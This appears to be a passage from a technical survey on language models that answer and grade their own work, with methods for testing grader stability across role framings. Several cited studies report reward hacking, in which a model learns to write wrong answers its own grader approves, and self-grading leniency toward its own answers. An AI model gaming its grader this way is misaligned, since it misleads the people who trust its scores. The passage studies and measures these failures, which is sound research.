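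The final model both wrote and graded proofs. Human experts gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using many attempts and repeated self-grading by the model. The grader started from human scores, but in the last two rounds of training, repeated machine grading replaced human labels entirely, so people didn't have to score every harder proof. Shao and colleagues checked that the machine labels matched expert judgement.

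*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) has no such check. It trains one model to write research reports and to choose the rubrics for scoring them. The model is rewarded for choosing rubrics that lead to stable, reproducible reports. This discourages arbitrary grading, but reports can also be stable because they make the same omissions every time.

A separate grader with fixed weights is another option. Xie and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, then used the probe to reward another model during training. That model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from the written verdicts of the larger Qwen3-8B. Training the answering model can't make a fixed grader more lenient, but that model can still learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

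### Higher scores without better answers

The scores a model gives its own answers can keep rising after the answers stop improving. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward for solutions that it approved when questioned about them. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept increasing. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would answer "Yes" to when grading.

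In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, graded its own answers without an answer key, and trained on its preferences with DPO. Zhou made it answer in a format that suppressed reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the share of its answers that the model approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

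Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Both roles share weights, so training could also have made the grader more lenient. To exclude that effect, Zhou had the grader from before training mark the new answers. On a smaller set of questions, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training. Graders from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers written after training. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the right answer, the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed, which suggests that rewarding the model with its own grades had widened it.

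The approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so there is less room for inflation when a model is usually right. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, its accuracy was 83.6%, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 points after training. Inflation does not always occur in weaker conditions either. It appeared in three of five training runs with Gemma-3-12B in both roles.

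Zhou's remedy is a stricter form of the self-reference method described earlier. The grader solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer and accepts only an exact match. When this method supplied the training reward for Qwen3-4B, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The method also relied on a grader that solved 93% of the problems, far more than the answering role did in its restricted format. In a programming test, a small grader that usually got the solution wrong did worse when it had to commit to its own solution first.

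### Consistency and correctness

The main objection to aligning the roles is that a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. In Zhou's experiment, the share of answers that the model approved, the simplest measure of consistency, rose to 94% while four in five answers were wrong. With the method of Li and colleagues, consistency on the task of changing an equation stayed at 97% between the second and third rounds, but the accuracy of the answers fell from 62.5% to 47.5%.

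*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result for a model that samples several answers and is rewarded for giving the most common one. During training, the probability of the model's initially most likely answer converges to 1, so the model becomes reliably right or reliably wrong depending on whether that answer is correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig raise the same worry about medical models in their consistency dilemma, though their evidence is thin.

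Li and colleagues reply that agreement is useful as a filter even though it doesn't guarantee correctness. Let a be the share of answers that are right, and suppose the grader accepts a share t of the right answers and f of the wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are right is

$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Filtering answers with the grader raises the share that are right whenever the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if 60% of answers are right and the grader accepts 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the approved answers are right. The filter helps most when the model makes different mistakes in the two roles.

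But training can remove the advantage of keeping only the answers a model approves. By Zhou's figures, about 28% of the answers that Qwen3-4B approved were right before self-training. Afterwards about 21% were, barely higher than the share among all its answers. A filter that was useful in the first round can become almost useless once the model has learned to write answers that pass it. Li and colleagues avoided this in most of their tasks, perhaps because they ran only three rounds and trained on verdicts as well as answers.

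Another reply is that inconsistency is evidence of error. If a model answers 15 and then rejects 15 under the same standard, we can tell without an answer key that at least one output is wrong. Pres and colleagues (2026) go further and argue for self-consistency as a training goal. Yet a contradiction doesn't show which output is wrong, and training can remove it by changing either one. Choosing correctly takes some outside information, though perhaps not much. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the grader the right answer for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the late collapse in accuracy.

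## How to test whether grades are stable across roles

A grader is stable across roles if its grades for the same answer vary no more when only the role framing changes than when an identical prompt runs twice. The framing covers where the answer appears in the conversation, who is named as its author, and whether the model has just answered the question itself. A test needs pairs of prompts that differ in only one of these respects, and repeated runs of identical prompts to measure ordinary variation. It also needs changes that should affect the grade, because a grader that always replies "Pass" would give stable grades too.

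The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, the questions, the answers and the rubric.
2. Collect right and wrong answers from the model under test and from other sources.
3. Grade each answer several times with the same prompt, then with reworded prompts.
4. Change one feature of the role framing at a time.
5. Reverse the rubric or plant errors in the answers, and check that the grades follow.

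### Changes that should move a grade and changes that shouldn't

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define both kinds of change. Let f be the model, x an input and g some change to the input. The model is invariant under g if

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

and equivariant if

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

where g′ is a matching change to the output. For a grader, x is the whole grading prompt and f(x) is the verdict. Moving an answer from a user's message to the assistant's previous turn is a change that should leave the verdict alone, so the test is for invariance. Replacing a criterion with its exact opposite should turn every Pass into a Fail and every Fail into a Pass. Here g′ swaps the two verdicts, and the test is for equivariance.

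Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a measure of consistency with useless outputs, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) deals with the same problem by scoring each grader on both invariance under edits that preserve the quality in question and sensitivity to small edits that alter it. When the seven graders were set to an invariance of at least 0.90, they scored 0.945 on invariance and only 0.319 on sensitivity.

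Neither score means much alone. A grader that decides by coin toss changes its verdict after half of all meaningful edits, which looks better than a score of 0.319, but it also changes its verdict after half of the meaningless ones.

The rubric determines which edits are meaningless. *SANE* (2026) points out that formatting may be irrelevant to whether a text is faithful to its source but matter a lot to whether it looks professional. Role framing is easier to classify, since few rubrics make a grade depend on who wrote the answer or which turn contains it.

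### What to hold fixed

The test should first make sure that both roles use the same model version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a grader with another version can change its overall strictness and its ability to tell answers apart, and that these can change independently. Subtracting a constant from the new scores corrects only the strictness. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had increasingly large versions of the open model Qwen3 choose between answers. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest version to 61.7% with the next smallest. If the two roles had used different versions, a difference of that size could have been mistaken for an effect of the role.

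A model version can also disappear during an experiment. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini model before the planned comparison. Alternating between the role framings, rather than finishing all the runs in one first, is safer because any unannounced change to the service will affect both.

Ideally, each question has a right and a wrong answer from the model under test, and a right and a wrong answer from another source. The model's own answers are essential because self-attribution bias in coding was much weaker on other models' patches. The experimenter can collect them by sampling the model many times in the answering role and marking the results with an answer key, a test program or human graders. The grader under test can't do this marking, because the experiment is meant to measure its errors.

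Some questions will yield no wrong answers because the model always gets them right. Planting an error in a right answer doesn't solve this, because the model didn't write the error. These questions can still supply right answers, but the wrong answers will then come from harder questions. Testers should therefore compare the model's own answers with answers from other sources on the same questions wherever possible.

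Each prompt should contain only one candidate answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), graders rated the same answer differently when the prompt included other answers to the question. Mistral-7B rated it higher when the other answers were right and lower when they were wrong, while other graders did the opposite. Both framings should also allow the same amount of reasoning and use the same scale.

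### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when a grader is given the same prompt again. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always picks the most likely token, doesn't eliminate these changes. Ayyagari ran four graders ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, using the same model versions throughout. The graders either chose between two answers or scored a single one. The share of pairwise verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable grader. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services batch requests and distribute them over hardware, which can alter tiny rounding errors, but did not test this.

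Most of the changes occurred on close calls. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9% overall and about 40% on items that ever flipped, which implies that only about one item in eight was unstable. A test with only obvious answers would therefore have a very low noise floor but would be unlikely to detect an effect of the role.

The grading prompt can affect the stability of grades as much as the model does. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) compared four grading prompts in *L2-Bench*, their benchmark for designing language lessons. The prompts varied in whether they included a reference answer and whether they asked for a critique before the verdict. Each grader judged 76 criteria three times at its default temperature. The table shows the percentage of criteria on which the three verdicts differed.

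| Grader | Reference, verdict only | Reference, critique first | No reference, verdict only | No reference, critique first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 10.5 | 23.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 14.5 |

Asking for a critique made the verdicts less repeatable in seven of the eight comparisons. The average difference in these figures is about nine percentage points, although the paper's text gives about five. The critique prompts also contained worked examples, so the critique may not be the only cause. Edgell and colleagues classified 101 unstable cases, 41 of which concerned where to draw the line between a pass and a fail.

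Sonnet 4.6's perfect score doesn't rule out occasional changes in its grades. If no changes appear in n independent trials, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 76 criteria, that is about 4%. The limit could be higher here because the criteria came from only five tasks and so weren't fully independent.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found much less variation. They ran 12 models with three prompts each, five times at temperature zero, on 534 items with human labels. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%, and the type of prompt hardly affected it. Most of the items concerned harmful or unwanted content, which may be easier to classify than the quality of a lesson plan. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old by current standards.

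Numerical scores vary too. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), current models scored the same project three times on a percentage scale. The highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 6 points for first drafts and almost 4 points for final versions. Overall, 51% of the score changes after the last revision were within the grader's own noise, and the share ranged from 29% for GPT-6 Sol to 76% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A three-point role effect would therefore be undetectable in a single grade, but averaging over many answers could reveal it.

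These rates are not directly comparable, because the studies count changes differently. Suppose a grader passes an answer with probability π. Two runs disagree with probability 2π(1 − π), while three runs are not unanimous with probability 3π(1 − π), which is 1.5 times as high. Edgell and colleagues' 27.6% therefore corresponds to about 18% between two runs. A role comparison compares one run with another, so its noise floor should be the rate of disagreement between two runs. Weng and colleagues calculated theirs this way, by repeating each prompt three times and counting disagreements among the three pairs of runs.

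Two or three repeats per answer are enough to estimate an average rate over a few hundred answers, but settling the verdict on a single answer takes more repeats. In Yagubyan's close pairwise comparisons, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability.

Repeating the same prompt would, by itself, set the baseline for variation too low, because changing the role also changes some of the wording. For example, "the answer below" may become "your answer above". Rewording the grading instructions several times without changing the role shows how much wording alone affects the grades. People should check that the reworded versions mean the same thing, as Weng and colleagues' annotators did. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini had a test-retest reliability of 0.896 when prompts were repeated, but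 changed 38% of its choices when the two answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2.2% after the swap.

### Changing one thing at a time

With the noise floor in place, each role comparison changes a single feature.

| Comparison | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Answer in a user's message, in a new conversation | Same answer in the assistant's previous turn |
| Stated author | "Another model wrote this answer" | "You wrote this answer" |
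| Earlier work | Model grades the answer straight away | Model first answers the question itself, then grades the candidate |

For the position comparison, the experimenter can create the second prompt by saving the conversation in which the model wrote an answer and adding a request for a grade. This reproduces the model's real situation. The first prompt must contain the same question and any documents from that conversation.

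Running the position comparison on other models' answers as well, as Khullar and colleagues did, separates the effect of the format from that of authorship. Let D be the average score in the previous-turn format minus the average score in a new conversation. Then

$$D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{other}}$$

is the part of the shift that depends on authorship. If scores rise by 1.8 points for the model's own answers and 0.3 for the others, the format alone accounts for about 0.3 points and the remaining 1.5 are specific to its own work. This is more informative when the own and other answers are equally good, since a score of 9 has less room to rise than a score of 4.

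Comparing grades with and without earlier work in the conversation requires an extra control. When a model answers the question before grading, its answer stays in the context and can serve as a reference, but it also makes the conversation longer. A third condition, in which the model first answers an unrelated question of similar length, would isolate the effect of length. As with self-reference, a change in grades after answering the same question is an improvement if the model rejects more wrong answers, and a fault if it rejects right answers that differ from its own.

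### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model grades 200 of its own answers twice with the same rubric, once in a new conversation and once with the answer as its previous turn.

| | Pass in previous turn | Fail in previous turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in new conversation | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Fail in new conversation | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The two verdicts agree on 170 answers, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

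$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. The model passes 50% of the answers in one framing and 61% in the other, so

$$P_e = 0.50 \times 0.61 + 0.50 \times 0.39 = 0.50, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.70$$

The right comparison for a kappa of 0.70 is the grader's agreement with itself when the same prompt runs twice. If 4% of verdicts change between those two runs and half of the answers pass, the kappa for self-agreement is 0.92, so the change of framing has lowered agreement considerably. A widely used scale, which Edgell and colleagues also follow, still classes 0.70 as "substantial" agreement.

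Kappa also doesn't show in which direction the verdicts moved. McNemar's test does, using only the answers whose verdict changed. If the framing had no effect, a change from fail to pass would be as likely as the reverse. With b changes in one direction and c in the other,

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{26 - 4}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 4.0$$

If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 times in 100,000. The pass rate rose by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16. This calculation treats the 200 answers as independent. If they are four answers to each of 50 questions, the interval should be calculated by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to get similar treatment.

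McNemar's test can miss a real effect. If 15 verdicts had changed in each direction, z would be zero even though 15% of verdicts had changed. The excess flip rate, which Weng and colleagues used for rewritten policies, detects such changes. In this example, it is 15% − 4% = 11 percentage points.

What the excess measures becomes clear from the probabilities for one answer. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be its chances of passing in the two framings. Subtracting the average disagreement on a repeat from the disagreement between the framings gives

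$$\big[\pi_1(1-\pi_2) + \pi_2(1-\pi_1)\big] - \big[\pi_1(1-\pi_1) + \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\big] = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)^2$$

The excess flip rate is the average squared change in the chance of passing, provided the experimenter measures repeats in both framings and averages them. Squaring makes small changes hard to see. If the framing raised every answer's chance of passing by 0.1, the pass rate would rise by 10 points but the excess flip rate would be only 1%. McNemar's test is better at detecting such a uniform shift, so it helps to use both measures.

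In this case they agree. Ordinary variation would produce about eight changes, four in each direction. There were four changes from pass to fail, about as many as expected, and 26 from fail to pass, 22 more than expected.

The next question is whether the framing makes the grader worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it also gives scores out of 10, with these averages:

| Answers | New conversation | Previous turn | Shift |
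|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3.1 | 4.9 | +1.8 |
| Right | 8.6 | 8.8 | +0.2 |
| Gap | 5.5 | 3.9 | −1.6 |

With the average shifts, a wrong answer that scores 6 in a new conversation would score 7.8 when it appears in the previous turn. A right answer that scores 7 would score 7.2, so the wrong answer would rank higher. If the scores for right answers and for wrong answers each followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the shifts would lower the AUROC from about 0.97 to 0.92.

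A constant shift of one point would be less harmful, because the answers would keep their order. More wrong answers would pass a fixed threshold of 7, but raising the threshold to 8 would undo that. Changing the threshold can't fix the unequal shift, because wrong answers would need a larger correction, and the grader is there to find out which answers are wrong. On a bounded scale, even constant leniency may become unequal, since an answer that already scores 10 can't go any higher.

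### Reversing the rubric

A grader that passed all 200 answers in both framings would have 100% agreement and no excess flips. Its kappa would be undefined, because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100%. Reversing the rubric would identify such a grader, because it would pass every answer under both a criterion and its opposite.

The reversed criterion has to be an exact negation of the original. Otherwise, a verdict that doesn't reverse may still be correct, as in Bagaria and colleagues' experiment.

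When token probabilities are available, the reversal can also separate a grader's judgement from its tendency to say Yes. Suppose the log-odds of Yes are the sum of a judgement m, which changes sign when the criterion does, and a bias b, which doesn't:

$$\ell = m + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{reversed}} = -m + b$$

The bias b, or the grader's readiness to approve, is then half the sum of the two log-odds, and the judgement m is half the difference. Log-odds of 2.0 and −0.6 give a bias of 0.7 and a judgement of 1.3. A grader with log-odds of 3 both times has a bias of 3 and a judgement of zero. Real graders won't follow this sum exactly, but it is a useful check on whether a change of framing has affected the judgement or only the bias.

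Negations are also hard to follow. Edgell and colleagues attributed 11 of their 101 unstable cases to confusion about negation, so a verdict that fails to reverse may reflect a reading error. Editing the answer instead avoids this problem. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites a response so that it clearly violates the rubric but keeps its topic and structure, which should flip the verdict. It pairs these edits with paraphrases and layout changes that should leave the verdict unchanged.

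Both kinds of check should run in every framing. A grader might reject 80% of the planted errors when the answers appear in a new conversation, but only 55% when they appear as its own previous turn. That drop would be a role effect even if its verdicts on the unedited answers stayed the same.

### Linking grades to the model's own answers

A test of stability across framings involves only grades. To check whether the grades are also consistent with the model's own answers, the experimenter has to record how it answers the same questions.

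One answer per question is too few to test whether a model's grades are stable. A model might answer A in 60% of samples and B in 40%, but always pass A and fail B when grading. It would then reject 40% of its own answers, even though its grades never change and may reflect a sensible preference for A. If the experimenter samples each question at least 20 times and groups answers that mean the same thing, they can compare how often the model gives each answer with how often it passes that answer.

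The probability that a model gives an answer can be lower than the probability that it grades that answer as right, because a right answer can be rare, but for a coherent agent it is never higher. If a model gives an answer in 14 of 20 samples but passes it in only 3 of 20 gradings, the two roles conflict, and rarity can't explain why. The comparison is fair only if the grading prompt asks whether the answer is right and contains no information that the answering prompt lacked. Comparing rankings of several answers requires correcting their probabilities for frequency.

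The experimenter can also use the records to check whether missing knowledge contributes to the grader's leniency in the previous turn. This means comparing the grader's accuracy on questions it answers correctly with its accuracy on the rest, separately for wrong and right candidate answers. If the leniency appears only on questions the model can't answer, missing knowledge is part of the cause. If the leniency also appears on questions the model gets right in nearly every sample, the framing probably keeps the model from using what it knows.

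### Refusals and unreadable verdicts

Graders don't always return a usable verdict. Biskupski and Kleber found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful content, and content filters forced them to drop three OpenAI models from the study. Some graders answered "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not similar". In a trial run, Ayyagari's program couldn't parse about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, so Ayyagari switched to a setting that forces the model to choose from a fixed list.

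A program that quietly replaces unreadable outputs can create or hide a role effect. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two graders debated which of two answers was better. When the program couldn't read a verdict in the opening round, it recorded a vote for A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the opening round and the final one. Because nobody had saved the raw replies, Yang and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from verdicts that became readable.

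A refusal should count as a separate outcome, neither a pass nor a fail, and so should a reply that is still unreadable after a fixed number of retries. Edgell and colleagues allowed one retry, with an added message about the error. Since that message changes the prompt, the log should show which verdicts were given after it.

McNemar's test then uses only the answers with a readable verdict in both framings, as Yang and colleagues did in their comparisons of versions. But the excluded answers could change the flip rate. Suppose the invented experiment began with 212 answers, and 12 had no readable verdict in one framing. The flip rate would be 14% if none of the 12 had really changed and 20% if all of them had. Reporting that range is better than reporting the 15% alone. If the model refuses much more often in one framing, that difference is also an effect of the role.

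### Stable grades that are wrong

A grader can pass all the invariance tests and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100, and had nine people score the same answers.

| Grader | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over people's scores |
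|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable grader was the less accurate one, so a role test needs labels from outside the model, at least for a sample of the answers. The graders' low figures are unlikely to be due to the answers being hard to rank. GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, wrote the answers, so most of them may have been poor, but the human scores still had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other.

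When labels are scarce, disagreement and instability can still suggest which individual grades to check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a method for panels of graders that choose between two answers. They model the log-odds that grader j prefers the first answer to item i under condition c as

$$a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \text{noise}$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's underlying preference on the item, $a_j$ is how strongly the grader follows it, and $b_j$ is the grader's general lean towards the first answer. The effect of the condition has a part that all graders share, $\delta_c$, and a part specific to each grader, $\kappa_{jc}$. The conditions in the study included swapping the two answers and making the rubric stricter. A change of role framing could be another condition, though Ba and colleagues didn't test one.

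The method calculates three warning signs for each item: how undecided the panel is, how uncertain or out of line each grader's confidence is given what the others prefer, and how much the preference depends on the condition. It converts each sign to a percentile z between 0 and 1, using other unlabelled items, and combines them into a risk score:

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

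Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give a risk of 0.66, while their average is 0.53, so one strong warning has more influence than it would in an average. The table shows how often the panel's majority vote was wrong on all test items, on the half with the lowest risk, and on the half rated safest by the best of four simpler scores.

| Benchmark | All items | Lowest-risk half | Best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|
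| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

The improvement over simpler scores is small, and the last benchmark had only 40 test items. But a low risk score at least halved the error rate on two of the five benchmarks without any labels. The method can't detect a mistake that every grader makes confidently under every condition, so it can guide human checks but not replace them.

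### Which results count against stability

The experimenter should set the criteria for stability before looking at the grades. Weng and colleagues, for example, decided in advance that an excess flip rate above 5% would matter in practice. A stricter limit makes sense where a single wrong approval could do serious harm.

A grader fails the test if its excess flip rate is clearly above the limit, or if its pass rate shifts by more than an agreed amount. The invented grader fails both of these checks. A grader also fails if the share of planted errors it catches drops, or if its AUROC is lower in one framing. A lower AUROC counts as a failure even when few verdicts change, because it means the grader has become worse at ranking answers.

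If rewording the instructions changes nearly as many verdicts as changing the role, the grader is unstable, but the role isn't the main reason. In the invented example, a paraphrase rate of 13% would leave little of the 15% to attribute to the role. Making several comparisons also raises the odds of a chance finding. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Yang and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons of neighbouring model versions, and only two remained significant. The example's result, with a p-value of about 0.00006, would easily remain significant after the same correction.

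A grader can be called stable only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the limit. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small test can miss a large effect. Even if no verdict changes in 50 answers, the true flip rate could be as high as 6%. A test with a 5% limit therefore needs at least 60 answers if no verdict changes, and several hundred if some change by chance.
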